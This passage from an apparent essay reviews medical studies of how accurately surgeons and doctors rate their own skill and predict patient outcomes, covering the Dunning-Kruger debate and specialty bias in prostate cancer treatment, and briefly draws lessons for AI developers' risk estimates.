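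This can't explain why people judge their performance more accurately after watching it on video, because the performance itself hasn't changed. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) describes a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients whose hearts have stopped. Of the 36 who failed their test, only three realized it at first. After watching themselves on video, 17 did, though more than half still didn't.

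Some mistakes are too small for a surgeon to notice. To fit a cochlear implant, a surgeon slides a thin electrode into the inner ear, where rough handling can destroy the patient's remaining hearing. Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, asked 30 specialists to insert two electrodes each into artificial ears fitted with sensors, and to rate from 1 to 10 how gently they had done it. The surgeons had a median of 20 years' experience with the operation. Their ratings were unrelated to a score the researchers calculated from force, pressure and movement (a correlation of −0.08). They also couldn't tell which of their two insertions had gone better, even when they rated one at least three points above the other.

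Surgeons who had done fewer than 50 insertions scored significantly worse than the rest, so practice did improve the operation itself. Aebischer and colleagues think the self-ratings failed because the force peaks are often too faint to feel and the electrode's movements too small to see. Nobody's hearing was at risk in this experiment, so it can't show how much the undetected roughness would have harmed patients.

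Surgeons don't always overrate themselves. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* compares chief residents' ratings of their own work in stomach and esophagus operations with ratings from the senior surgeons supervising them. The supervisors judged the residents, who were near the end of their training, competent in 35.8% of evaluations, while the residents judged themselves competent in only 20.6%. The supervisors may have been generous, or trainees may be modest about difficult operations. Either way, an outsider who automatically marked down surgeons' self-ratings would have moved these residents' ratings further from their supervisors' ratings.

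### Whether surgeons who overrate themselves have worse results

In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) studied patient outcomes for 25 surgeons who perform weight-loss operations. Each surgeon had volunteered a video of a typical sleeve gastrectomy, which removes much of the stomach and leaves a narrow tube. Surgeons rated their own videos, and peers rated them too, on a scale from 1 ("surgeon-in-training") to 5 ("master surgeon"). Varban and colleagues divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peers' rating and compared the six surgeons with the highest ratios to the six with the lowest.

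| | Six highest ratios | Six lowest ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating divided by peer rating | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Average peer rating | 2.98 | 3.79 |
| Complications after sleeve gastrectomy | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |
| Leaks after gastric bypass | 0.65% | 0.27% |

Even the surgeons with the lowest ratios rated themselves only about 6% lower than their peers rated them, so most of the 25 probably rated themselves at least as highly as their peers did.

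The surgeons who overrated themselves did worse on one measure, leaks of gut contents into the abdomen after gastric bypass. Their patients had more than twice the rate of these leaks. Bypass reroutes food past most of the stomach and is more complex than sleeve gastrectomy, the operation the surgeons had rated themselves on. After sleeve gastrectomy, their complication rate was no higher. The difference in leaks is also based on a small number of cases. The study covered 12,888 bypasses, and if all 25 surgeons had done equal numbers, each group of six would have had about 3,100 patients, with roughly 20 leaks in the group that overrated themselves and 8 in the other.

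The surgeons who overrated themselves may have had more leaks because they were less skilled, rather than because of the overrating itself. Their peers also rated them lower, and earlier studies had linked low peer ratings to more complications after weight-loss surgery. Researchers could separate the effects of skill and overrating by comparing surgeons whom peers rate equally but who rate themselves differently, though they would need many more than 25 surgeons.

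Peer ratings are also imperfect, so when a surgeon and a peer disagree about a video, the surgeon may be right. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* found no significant link between peer ratings of sleeve videos and overall complication rates, although the top-rated surgeons' patients had less bleeding and fewer repeat operations. DuCoin (2025), in *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video*, summarizes an experiment in which trained weight-loss surgeons watched videos of 25 sleeve operations and couldn't predict which 13 had led to complications.

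### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The least skilled doctors judge themselves least accurately, which resembles a famous result in psychology. In 1999, David Dunning and Justin Kruger tested Cornell undergraduates on humor, logic and grammar, and asked them how well they had done. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) recounts that students in the lowest quarter greatly overestimated their results, while those in the highest quarter were fairly accurate. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same knowledge to recognize a mistake as to avoid making it. For example, someone who has learned a wrong rule of grammar will give wrong answers and feel sure of them.

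But luck can produce much the same pattern among people who know their own ability exactly. Suppose 100 surgeons are equally skilled, and skill alone would earn each of them 70 points on a test. Luck adds ten points to half of the scores and takes ten off the others. If all the surgeons rate themselves at 70, the 50 who scored 60 seem to overrate themselves by ten points, and the 50 who scored 80 seem to underrate themselves by ten. If they all rate themselves five points too high, at 75, the low scorers seem to overrate themselves by 15 points and the high scorers seem to underrate themselves by only five, although everyone has the same bias.

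Krueger (a different psychologist from Kruger) and Mueller made this criticism in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). When they statistically removed either the effect of luck or people's general tendency to think themselves above average, low scorers no longer made larger errors than high scorers.

Random self-ratings have a different effect from random test scores. *Debunking the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2023) describes how researchers gave 1,154 imaginary people random test scores and random ratings of how they compared with others. People in the lowest quarter outperform 12.5% of the group on average, but their self-ratings average about the 50th percentile, so they overrate themselves by about 37.5 points. They have no less insight into their own skill than anyone else, because everyone's ratings are equally uninformative. But they do overrate themselves, and a patient who believed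 a doctor with such a self-rating would be misled. Dunning similarly argues that the misjudgments are real whatever causes them.

The limits of a scale can add to the effect, since someone who deserves 98 out of 100 has almost no room to guess too high. Magnus and Peresetsky collected predictions from 665 students in Moscow halfway through a statistics exam. They reproduced the pattern almost perfectly from random errors and a scale with limits at both ends, without assuming that weak students lacked insight.

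Dunning replies that the effect still appears in better tests. In one, researchers asked economics students to predict an exam result but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses, so that luck in the exam didn't affect who counted as a weak student. The effect was smaller but did not disappear. Among the 100 imaginary surgeons, sorting by an earlier test would make the difference between the groups disappear, because each group would include both lucky and unlucky surgeons.

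Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the 1999 experiments with more than 3,500 people in each. They compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In the first, everyone is equally good at telling whether their answers are right, while in the second, low scorers are worse at it. Low scorers overestimate their scores in both models, but the second fitted the data better. The difference in how well people judged their answers was modest, though. In the best fit for the grammar test, someone with a score of zero would misjudge 45% of their own answers and someone with a perfect score 35%, compared with 50% for guessing.

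Psychologists still debate whether the Dunning-Kruger effect exists (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025, *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*). *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reports a reanalysis of an earlier study of intelligence that again found no evidence for it. Low scorers probably do have somewhat less insight into their own ability, but the difference is much smaller than the usual graphs suggest.

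### Which medical findings survive the criticism

The claim that the least skilled doctors judge themselves least accurately is the most open to doubt. The family medicine residents in Davis and colleagues' review were placed in the lowest quarter based on their scores on the same exam they had tried to predict, so some were there through bad luck. *Self and peer assessment of pediatricians, psychiatrists and medicine specialists* similarly sorts 304 specialists by their peers' ratings. Averaging the ratings of about eight peers for each doctor reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it.

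The weak correlations in the review don't come from sorting doctors into groups, but luck can still make them look weaker than they are. If half the variation in both self-ratings and test scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Doctors may therefore judge their own skill better than these studies suggest. This kind of luck doesn't tend to turn a positive correlation negative, so the criticism doesn't apply to the knee-injection result, though a single inverse result among 20 comparisons could still be a fluke.

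Luck is less likely to explain the overall overestimation in Nayar and colleagues' review, because it raises some surgeons' scores and lowers others', and roughly cancels out over a whole group. Strict examiners could still make a group look overconfident. The cochlear implant study also avoids the distortion from luck, because Aebischer and colleagues did not sort surgeons by score before looking at their self-ratings. The gap between novices and experienced surgeons suggests that the scores measured something real.

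This problem affects part of Varban and colleagues' study. A surgeon whose peers happened to mark a video harshly would get both a lower peer rating and a higher ratio of self-rating to peer rating, so the low peer ratings among surgeons who "overrated" themselves are partly built into the method. The problem doesn't extend to the patients' leaks, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of the video.

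### Rating one's own skill and estimating a risk

A surgeon can overrate their own skill and still estimate the risk of an operation fairly well. Suppose that 0.4% of bypass patients nationally have a leak, and that a surgeon whose own rate is 0.65% believes they are better than average and tells a patient 0.3%. That is less than half the surgeon's actual rate, but the error is far smaller than the one British doctors made about the radiation from a leg arteriogram. Knowing the national figure limits how far the surgeon's vanity can distort the estimate. A high opinion of one's own skill also doesn't make a person optimistic about everything, since surgeons tend to overstate the risk that a patient will die.

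AI developers have no national figure to start from, so overconfidence could distort their estimates more, at least when those estimates depend on their own team's ability to find a dangerous flaw. But a ten-year estimate of extinction risk such as Hubinger's also depends on what other companies and governments will do, and evidence about how people rate their own skill has little bearing on that.

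The surgical studies also give some reason to trust experienced people's view of their own work when they can watch it again. Developers can reread the records of a model's tests much as a surgeon watches a video, which may teach them how often they miss flaws that show up in those records. If a flaw leaves no visible trace, developers are in the same position as the ear surgeons, who could not tell which of their two insertions had gone better.

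## Doctors' predictions for their patients, checked against outcomes

Researchers can also ask doctors to predict what will happen to particular patients, then compare the predictions with the outcomes. This is the medical evidence closest to what outsiders want from AI developers, because the doctor has to give a numerical estimate of a risk. It is also the best evidence against the idea that practitioners are simply optimists. Surgeons usually overestimate how many of their patients will die, while doctors caring for dying people usually overestimate how long those patients will live.

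### Surgeons' estimates of the risk of death

Two reviews cover surgeons' predictions. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) includes 27 studies with 20,898 patients. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) includes 34 studies with 33,657 patients, but 24 of the 34 were also in the earlier review, so the two largely describe the same evidence. In most of the studies, surgeons assessed real patients and estimated the risk without a formula. Researchers then counted the deaths, usually over 30 days.

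Surgeons were good at telling which patients were at higher risk. Eight studies in Yang and colleagues' review tested this for deaths, with c-statistics from 0.70 to 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The estimates themselves were too high. Dilaver and colleagues list these averages, along with the predictions of scoring tools, which are formulas that turn facts such as a patient's age and other illnesses into a probability:

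| Operation | Patients who died | Surgeons' average estimate | Scoring tool's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery (5,099 American patients) | 3.3% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Aortic valve replacement | 5.4% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| High-risk coronary bypass | 6.1% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vascular surgery | 6.1% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Emergency general surgery | 9.2% | 11% | 15.3% or 9.2%, depending on the tool |
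| Open heart surgery (Spain) | 10.5% | 10.8% | 18.2% |

Surgeons' estimates were too high in all six, ranging from barely above the actual rate to nearly double it. This variation makes the bias hard to correct. Halving the surgeons' estimates would have given almost exactly the right death rate for high-risk bypass, but only about half the right rate for the Spanish patients. The scoring tools often overestimated risk too, so some of the excess may have a shared cause. For instance, surgeons and scoring tools both rely on past patients, and operations may have become safer since.

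Yang and colleagues could compare estimated with actual deaths in six studies. In five of them, the estimates were about 1.5 to 2.2 times the actual number. In the sixth, surgeons underestimated deaths by roughly 30%, but that study used only 30 written cases. With a death rate of 7%, it must have included only about two deaths, so it is very weak evidence against the others.

Surgeons may be even more pessimistic than these figures suggest, because the studies include only patients who had an operation. Suppose a surgeon's estimates are right on average but err in both directions, and the surgeon refuses to operate when the estimate is above 20%. The surgeon then turns away some patients whose risk was overestimated and operates on some whose risk was underestimated. The operated patients should therefore do worse than predicted, but in these studies they did better. The figures could also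 overstate surgeons' pessimism. A surgeon who fears that a patient will die may arrange closer monitoring, and if that prevents the death, a good prediction looks too pessimistic.

### Where surgeons are too hopeful

Surgeons are pessimistic about death, but for complications in general, both reviews found overestimates in some studies and underestimates in others. Surgeons were also worse at telling which patients would have complications than which would die. Yang and colleagues suggest that complications are harder to predict because the word covers so many different events.

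Surgeons are most clearly optimistic about their own work. After removing a piece of bowel, a surgeon joins the two ends, and a leak from the join can be very dangerous. Dilaver and colleagues found two studies, with 274 patients, in which surgeons estimated the risk of a leak just after finishing the operation. In one study they expected leaks in 7.8% of patients and 13.6% had them, and in the other they expected 5% and 9.6% had them. The surgeons also could not tell which joins would leak. As Dilaver and colleagues point out, a surgeon is unlikely to make a join while expecting it to fail. A surgeon who has doubts can usually redo the join, so the remaining leaks come mostly from joins that looked sound.

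In several studies of spinal, orthopedic and brain surgery, surgeons were also too hopeful about lasting benefits, overestimating how well patients would function, how much their pain would ease or how satisfied they would be. A surgeon can therefore overestimate both the risk of death and the benefit to patients who survive. A patient who knew only that surgeons are pessimistic about deaths would raise the surgeon's estimate of benefit when it should be lowered.

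### Formulas, and formulas combined with surgeons

In all nine studies of deaths in Yang and colleagues' review, at least one scoring tool was better than the surgeons at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. Where tools did better, their c-statistic was higher by an average of only 0.05, and some of the comparisons were unfair to the surgeons. The Spanish researchers tested their formula on the same patients they had used to build it, and its advantage was no longer statistically significant when they tried it on a separate group. Other studies gave surgeons only a written summary, so they couldn't use anything they would have noticed by meeting the patient. The formulas were usually better at distinguishing which patients had complications too, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

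Surgeons and formulas use different information. Two studies examined surgeons' notes and found that most disagreements with the formula arose because the surgeon had considered different facts about the patient. That suggests combining them, and Yang and colleagues found five studies that tried. These are the c-statistics, with those of senior surgeons where a study also tested trainees:

| What they predicted | Surgeon alone | Formula alone | Combined |
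|---|---|---|---|
| Death after emergency surgery on a torn aorta | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Death after leg amputation | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Complications (study from 2023) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Complications (study from 2007) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Major heart complications (25 written cases) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The combination beat the formula in all five studies and the surgeon in three. On average it scored 0.04 above the formula and 0.07 above the surgeon. These gains are small, and the 2007 researchers tested their combined model on the same patients they used to tune it, which inflates its score. Still, the surgeons' judgment apparently included information the formulas lacked.

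In the amputation study, combining the surgeons' predictions with the formula's also improved calibration, because their errors ran in opposite directions and partly canceled out. Surgeons predicted 1.81 times as many deaths as occurred, the formula predicted 0.55 times as many, and the combined model predicted 0.85 times as many.

Showing surgeons a formula's estimate may work less well than combining it with their own by a fixed rule. In one experiment, four surgeons estimated the risk of death for 150 written emergency cases, with and without the estimates of a machine-learning tool called POTTER. Seeing POTTER's estimates made them better at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but they still did worse than the tool alone. They seem to have given POTTER too little weight relative to their own first impressions. Someone who wants the benefit of both should probably get the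 expert's estimate before showing them the formula's, then combine the two by a fixed rule.

### Whether experience helps

The reviews conflict on whether more experienced surgeons predict better. In three of the four studies with comparable figures in Yang and colleagues' review, consultants (fully qualified senior surgeons) ranked patients by risk better than trainees did. In the amputation study, the c-statistic for deaths was 0.79 for consultants and 0.70 for trainees. Consultants overestimated deaths by 81%, and trainees by 116%. But three of the four comparisons in Dilaver and colleagues' review leaned towards the trainees. The most striking reversal, which appears in both reviews, was for complications, where junior trainees scored 0.85, senior trainees 0.82 and consultants 0.76. However, 24 surgeons made 92% of those predictions, so a few unusual individuals could have produced the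 pattern.

That study tested the effect of feedback, which is more useful than comparing ages. After a first round of predictions, researchers told the surgeons what had happened to their patients, and the surgeons then made predictions for new ones. Their c-statistic rose from 0.78 to 0.90. Part of the improvement could have come from patients whose outcomes were easier to predict, because a standard scoring tool also did better in the second round. But the tool's c-statistic rose only from about 0.76 to 0.79, according to Dilaver and colleagues' figures. The study apparently had no comparison group without feedback, so the result is promising but needs repeating. Years of practice may help mainly when surgeons find out how their predictions turned out.

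### Doctors' forecasts for dying patients

The best-known study of doctors' predictions for dying patients, *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000), found strong optimism. In 1996, the researchers telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programs in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They could compare 468 forecasts, from 343 doctors, with the date of death. The doctors were giving researchers their best guess, so the optimism was not an attempt to comfort patients.

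Half of the patients died within 24 days. A forecast counted as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. By that measure, 20% of the doctors' forecasts were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival.

That last figure is easily misread because it is an average of ratios, which patients who die within days of a forecast push up enormously. Suppose a doctor gives two patients 60 days each, and one lives for 10 days and the other for 110. The doctor has their average survival exactly right, but the forecasts are 6 and 0.55 times the actual survival, which gives an average of 3.3. The doctors' median forecast of 77 days, about three times the median survival, is a fairer measure of their optimism.

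Christakis and Lamont broke the error down by how long patients lived and by how long doctors had predicted:

| Length of time | Average ratio of predicted to actual survival, for patients who lived this long | Average ratio, for patients whose doctor predicted this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 days | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| 31–90 days | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 91–180 days | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| More than 180 days | 0.7 | 18.7 |

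The results in the middle column arise partly because patients are grouped by how long they lived, and similar sorting exaggerates the Dunning-Kruger effect. Patients who died very soon include those with sudden complications that no doctor could have foreseen. The right-hand column groups patients by forecast, so it is the relevant one for a patient or relative who hears a forecast. A doctor who said "less than a month" was usually not far wrong by the standards of this study, but a forecast of more than six months was nearly worthless.

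Halving every forecast to correct for the optimism would have made the forecasts only marginally more accurate, as the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes noted in a commentary published with the study. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, so the forecasts were a poor guide to which patients would live longest. The imaginary optimist who halved every risk could be corrected completely because that doctor still ranked patients well.

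Later evidence also suggests that clinicians tend to overestimate survival, though usually by less than the Chicago doctors did. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016), the most recent systematic review of how long clinicians expect patients to live, covers 42 studies and more than 12,000 estimates. When clinicians named a length of time, the median forecast was too long in 13 comparisons and too short in five, and in three of those five it was short by six days or less. Pooling the studies would suggest that clinicians overestimate survival by a factor of about two, but White and colleagues warn against relying on that figure because the studies differ so much.

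Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues, in *Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival of patients attending Palliative Radiation Oncology*, published in 2026, analyzed 2,776 predictions that staff at a Canadian cancer center made between 2010 and 2014. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 30 days or 30% of the truth. By that standard 30.7% were correct, 47.1% were too long and 22.2% were too short. The most useful part is the comparison of professions:

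| Profession | Median prediction | Median actual survival | Predictions that were too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care physicians | 120 days | 91 days | 38.0% |
| Radiation oncologists | 180 days | 125 days | 47.8% |
| Radiation therapists | 180 days | 115 days | 43.3% |
| Pharmacists | 365 days | 152 days | 57.4% |

Radiation oncologists were much less optimistic than the pharmacists in the same clinic, even though the oncologists prescribe the radiation. This suggests that a stake in the treatment was not the main cause of optimism. Palliative care physicians, who see many people near death, did best. But radiation oncologists made most of the worst individual errors. Of the 47 patients who died within two weeks, nine had received a forecast of six months or more, eight of them from a radiation oncologist.

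Clinicians also often fail to foresee an imminent death. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 cancer patients. When doctors predicted that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that came that soon. Other studies ask clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 groups with 68,829 patients and found that clinicians had answered no for 69% of those who did die. That figure can't show how optimistic clinicians are, though, because a clinician who answered no for every patient would score 100%.

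In surgery, formulas have predicted outcomes better than clinicians. For patients with advanced cancer, however, *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication* reports that no tool has yet proved clearly better than clinicians' own predictions.

The evidence is again mixed on whether more experienced doctors predict more accurately. In Christakis and Lamont's study, the quarter of doctors with the most years in practice had 63% lower odds of being too optimistic rather than correct, and 78% lower odds of being too pessimistic. This advantage appeared only after they adjusted for other differences among the doctors and among their patients. White and colleagues found one other study in which more experienced doctors did better and several in which experience made no difference.

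### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Surgeons and hospice doctors may just be guessing, as the British GPs seem to have done when they overestimated both the benefits and the harms of drugs. Most surgical patients survive, so an unsure surgeon has more room to overestimate the risk of death than to underestimate it. If a hospice patient lives 24 days, the doctor's prediction can be too short by at most 24 days but too long by years.

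Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, surgeons should overestimate rare complications and underestimate common ones. The figures in the two reviews roughly fit that pattern. In the three studies where at least a third of patients had complications, surgeons expected only 68% to 79% of the true number. Where 30% had them, surgeons expected 109% of the true number. In the four studies where fewer than 20% had them, surgeons were close in one and much too high in the other three. The leaks don't fit the pattern, because surgeons expected too few even though leaks were fairly rare. The deaths don't fit either, because surgeons overestimated them most, by a factor of 2.19, in the study with the highest death rate. So uncertainty is probably part of the explanation, and surgeons are also somewhat pessimistic about death and optimistic about their own stitching.

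The same pull would make estimates of extinction risk from AI too high if the true risk is one in a thousand, and too low if catastrophe is nearly certain. An outsider therefore cannot determine which way to correct the estimates just from knowing that developers are uncertain.

Researchers also usually ask surgeons for the probability of death by a certain date but hospice doctors for a length of time, and there is some evidence that this difference matters. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists how long the worst-off 10%, half and the best-off 10% of patients like the one they were assessing would live. The answers for 102 patients were well calibrated. A commentary on CancerNetwork describes a large American study, SUPPORT, that asked physicians for the chance that a seriously ill patient would live for two months or six.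 Their six-month answers were not clearly more optimistic or pessimistic than a statistical model's. In a study that White and colleagues reviewed, the same doctors and nurses did better with probabilities than with lengths of time, but the scoring was more lenient for probabilities, since any answer of 70% or more counted as right if the patient lived.

There is little evidence that attachment to the patient causes doctors' optimism, though it is a popular explanation. In another commentary on Christakis and Lamont's study, the physician Julia Smith recalls a woman with breast cancer whose bleeding she had hoped to reverse. Smith avoided discussing resuscitation for fear of frightening her, and that night the patient went into intensive care. Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who had known a patient longer were more likely to be wrong, but the figure they report is for excessive pessimism.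 Each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly pessimistic forecast by 12%. If attachment made doctors optimistic, longer acquaintance should have led mainly to overestimates of survival. A larger British study in White and colleagues' review, with nearly 1,000 patients, found that accuracy did not depend on how long the clinician had known the patient.

Fear of blame might make surgeons pessimistic, because a patient's death is harder to explain after a predicted risk of 2% than after one of 10%. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons overstate risks as a precaution, and Dilaver and colleagues report a similar suggestion, that low expectations let most patients do better than expected. A German study found that predictions overstated complications for planned operations and understated them for emergencies. Fear of blame could explain this, since surgeons have more to answer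 for when the patient could have waited, but so could uncertainty alone, since complications are more common after emergencies. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the risks surgeons give patients with those they report in an anonymous survey, but neither review reports such a comparison. Yang and colleagues also suggest, again without a test, that surgeons remember patients who died better than those who went home.

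Researchers have partly tested whether surgeons are thinking about a longer period than 30 days when they estimate the risk of death. In the study of high-risk bypass, surgeons weren't told what period to consider, and their estimate was almost twice the death rate at 30 days but only 9% above the rate at 180 days. For the 5,099 heart patients, the estimates were too high at 30 days and too low at one year. Thinking about a longer period probably explains much of the surgeons' apparent pessimism. It can't explain all of it, because surgeons in the amputation study gave separate estimates for 30 days and one year, and both were too high.

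Doctors' accuracy may also depend on whether they learn what happened to their patients. Surgeons hear about deaths and complications in the first weeks, and hospitals often audit them, but surgeons rarely follow patients for more than a year. This fits their poor record at predicting long-term results, and the feedback experiment also supports a link between feedback and accuracy. A doctor who refers someone to a hospice may also never learn how long the patient lived. But Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who had referred more patients in the past year were no more accurate, so handling more cases does not seem to be enough to improve predictions.

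### Better estimates and unchanged decisions

Sacks and colleagues tested whether more accurate risk estimates lead surgeons to make different decisions. They gave a national sample of American surgeons four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. They randomly assigned 384 surgeons to see only the cases and the rest to also see figures from a risk calculator. All the surgeons estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating, and rated how likely they were to recommend an operation.

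Dilaver and colleagues report that surgeons who saw the calculator judged the risk more accurately, and disagreed less with one another, than surgeons who did not. The cases existed only on paper, so accuracy here means closeness to the calculator's own figure. Seeing the calculator made surgeons no more or less likely to recommend operating.

Surgeons do consider risk when deciding whether to operate. *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), a companion study, used similar cases and found wide disagreement. Even on the question where surgeons agreed most, their answers ranged from 4% to 100%. Surgeons were less likely to recommend operating when they saw more danger in it, and more likely to when they saw more danger in not operating. Together, their judgments of risk and benefit explained 39% of the variation in decisions, leaving most of it to other factors,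 such as training or how a surgeon weighs a quick death against a slow decline. A surgical risk calculator also provides little information about what happens to a patient who does not have the operation, and surgeons' judgment of that was most strongly linked to their decisions.

Interviews with emergency surgeons suggest another reason. In *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, surgeons who had a clear preference described using a calculator to persuade the patient to accept it, or to confirm an estimate they had already made. One said a calculator was useful "if you want to stack the deck against surgery".

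## Specialists who favour the treatment they provide

The surgeons who used a risk calculator to persuade patients had already decided which option was best. To decide that, doctors have to compare their own treatment with one that someone else provides, and they could get the comparison wrong even if they estimated the risks of their own treatment well. Prostate cancer is a good test because two specialties offer rival treatments for it and a large randomized trial has compared the results.

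Localized prostate cancer has not spread beyond the prostate. Urologists usually diagnose it, and they can remove the whole prostate (radical prostatectomy). Radiation oncologists can instead treat it with radiotherapy, either by aiming beams from outside the body over several weeks or by implanting radioactive sources in the prostate (brachytherapy). The third option is active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer with blood tests and biopsies and treat it only if it changes. Many of these cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else first, so some men risk more from the side effects of treatment than from the cancer.

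### What each specialty recommends

*Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (Fowler, McNaughton Collins and colleagues, 2000) reports a 1998 survey of 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists in the United States. For men with a moderately aggressive localized cancer who could expect to live more than ten years, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists thought surgery and external radiotherapy were equally good.

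Most radiation oncologists therefore didn't claim that their treatment was better, although for most types of cancer each group was still significantly more likely to recommend its own. Even calling the two treatments equal can favour radiotherapy, because the patient has usually seen a urologist first. If the urologist recommended surgery, hearing that radiotherapy is just as good gives the patient a reason to reconsider.

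The two groups reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so in 1998 they seem to have disagreed mainly about benefits. Neither group favored leaving the cancer untreated, except in men with very mild cancers and less than ten years to live.

In a later national survey, the two specialties disagreed about harms too. Kim, Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life*, mailed questions to 1,366 specialists, and just over half of those in each specialty replied. Each specialty thought its own treatment was better for survival, in both low-risk and high-risk cancer, and caused less urine leakage. For one type of moderately aggressive cancer, 87.5% of urologists recommended surgery, compared with 20.9% of radiation oncologists.

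Canadian specialists were less sharply divided. *Recommendations by Canadian urologists and radiation oncologists* reports that 60% of urologists and 21% of radiation oncologists thought surgery "definitely" improved survival. But for men at intermediate risk, 98% of the urologists and 70% of the radiation oncologists recommended surgery. A radiation oncologist who recommends surgery is giving testimony against interest, a statement that would disadvantage the speaker if others believed it. A patient could reasonably give that advice more weight than the same advice from a urologist.

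### Advice to the same patients

Doctors may answer a questionnaire differently from how they advise a real patient. Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, analyzed recordings of consultations at a university hospital in the American Midwest between 2010 and 2014. All 108 patients had low- or intermediate-risk cancer, and each saw both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. The researchers noted which treatment each doctor recommended most strongly, or more than one if the doctor presented them as equally good.

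| Treatment recommended, alone or as an equal choice | Urologists | Radiation oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 79% | 57% |
| Radiotherapy | 31% | 68% |
| Active surveillance | 31% | 35% |

The two doctors gave the same advice to only 33 of the 108 men (30.6%). That figure exaggerates how opposed they were, because Delaney and colleagues counted only exact matches as agreement. In 23 of the 75 mismatches, the urologist recommended only surgery and the radiation oncologist presented surgery and radiotherapy as equally good. In just 14, the urologist recommended only surgery and the radiation oncologist only radiotherapy. When the two doctors agreed, they most often recommended only surveillance.

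Both doctors were advising the same man in each case, so differences between patients can't explain their disagreement. Agreement was also no more likely at a particular age or cancer grade, though 108 patients may be too few to reveal such a pattern.

Most of the men with treatment records (62 of 105) had a treatment that both doctors had recommended. Another 22 had one that only the radiation oncologist had recommended, and 15 had one that only the urologist had recommended. The other six chose something that neither doctor had put first.

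A much larger study linked the treatment men received to the specialists they had visited. Thomas Jang and colleagues examined the records of 85,088 men aged 65 or older who were on Medicare, a US public health insurance program, and were diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1994 and 2002. Half saw only urologists and 44% saw both urologists and radiation oncologists, ecancer reports. Among the men who saw only a urologist, 5% had radiotherapy, compared with 83% of those who also saw a radiation oncologist.

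Those two percentages come from a commentary by Cooperberg (2010), in *Specialist visits (urologist, radiation oncologist, medical oncologist) are strongly associated with treatment*. Cooperberg, who is a urologist, warns that they don't show that the visits caused the treatment. Most men who have radiotherapy see a radiation oncologist first, so there would be a large gap even if radiation oncologists never tried to persuade anyone. Cooperberg was more disturbed by the treatment of men aged 80 or older. Doctors left the cancer untreated in 45.3% of those who saw only a urologist, but in 8.2% of those who also saw a radiation oncologist. The same objection applies here, since a urologist has little reason to refer a man who has already decided against treatment.

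Wallis, Morton and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of selection and referral biases*, tried to reduce this problem by comparing similar men in Ontario. They matched 5,708 pairs on age, general health and cancer risk. In each pair, one man saw a radiation oncologist within 90 days of diagnosis and the other saw only a urologist. Among low-risk men, 56.1% of those who saw a radiation oncologist had surgery or radiotherapy within a year, compared with 13.3% of the others. Nearly all of the extra treatment was radiotherapy. But Wallis and colleagues could not match the men on which treatment they wanted, and a man who already wanted radiotherapy would ask to see someone who provides it. The 108 recorded patients are therefore better evidence about doctors' preferences than either of these larger studies.

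### What a randomized trial found

The two specialties in Kim and colleagues' survey can't both be right that their own treatment saves more lives, and both are wrong if the treatments work equally well. Ordinary medical records are a poor way to find out which treatment saves more lives. As Cooperberg notes, doctors use radiotherapy more often, relative to surgery, for more dangerous cancers, and this makes radiotherapy look less effective than it is.

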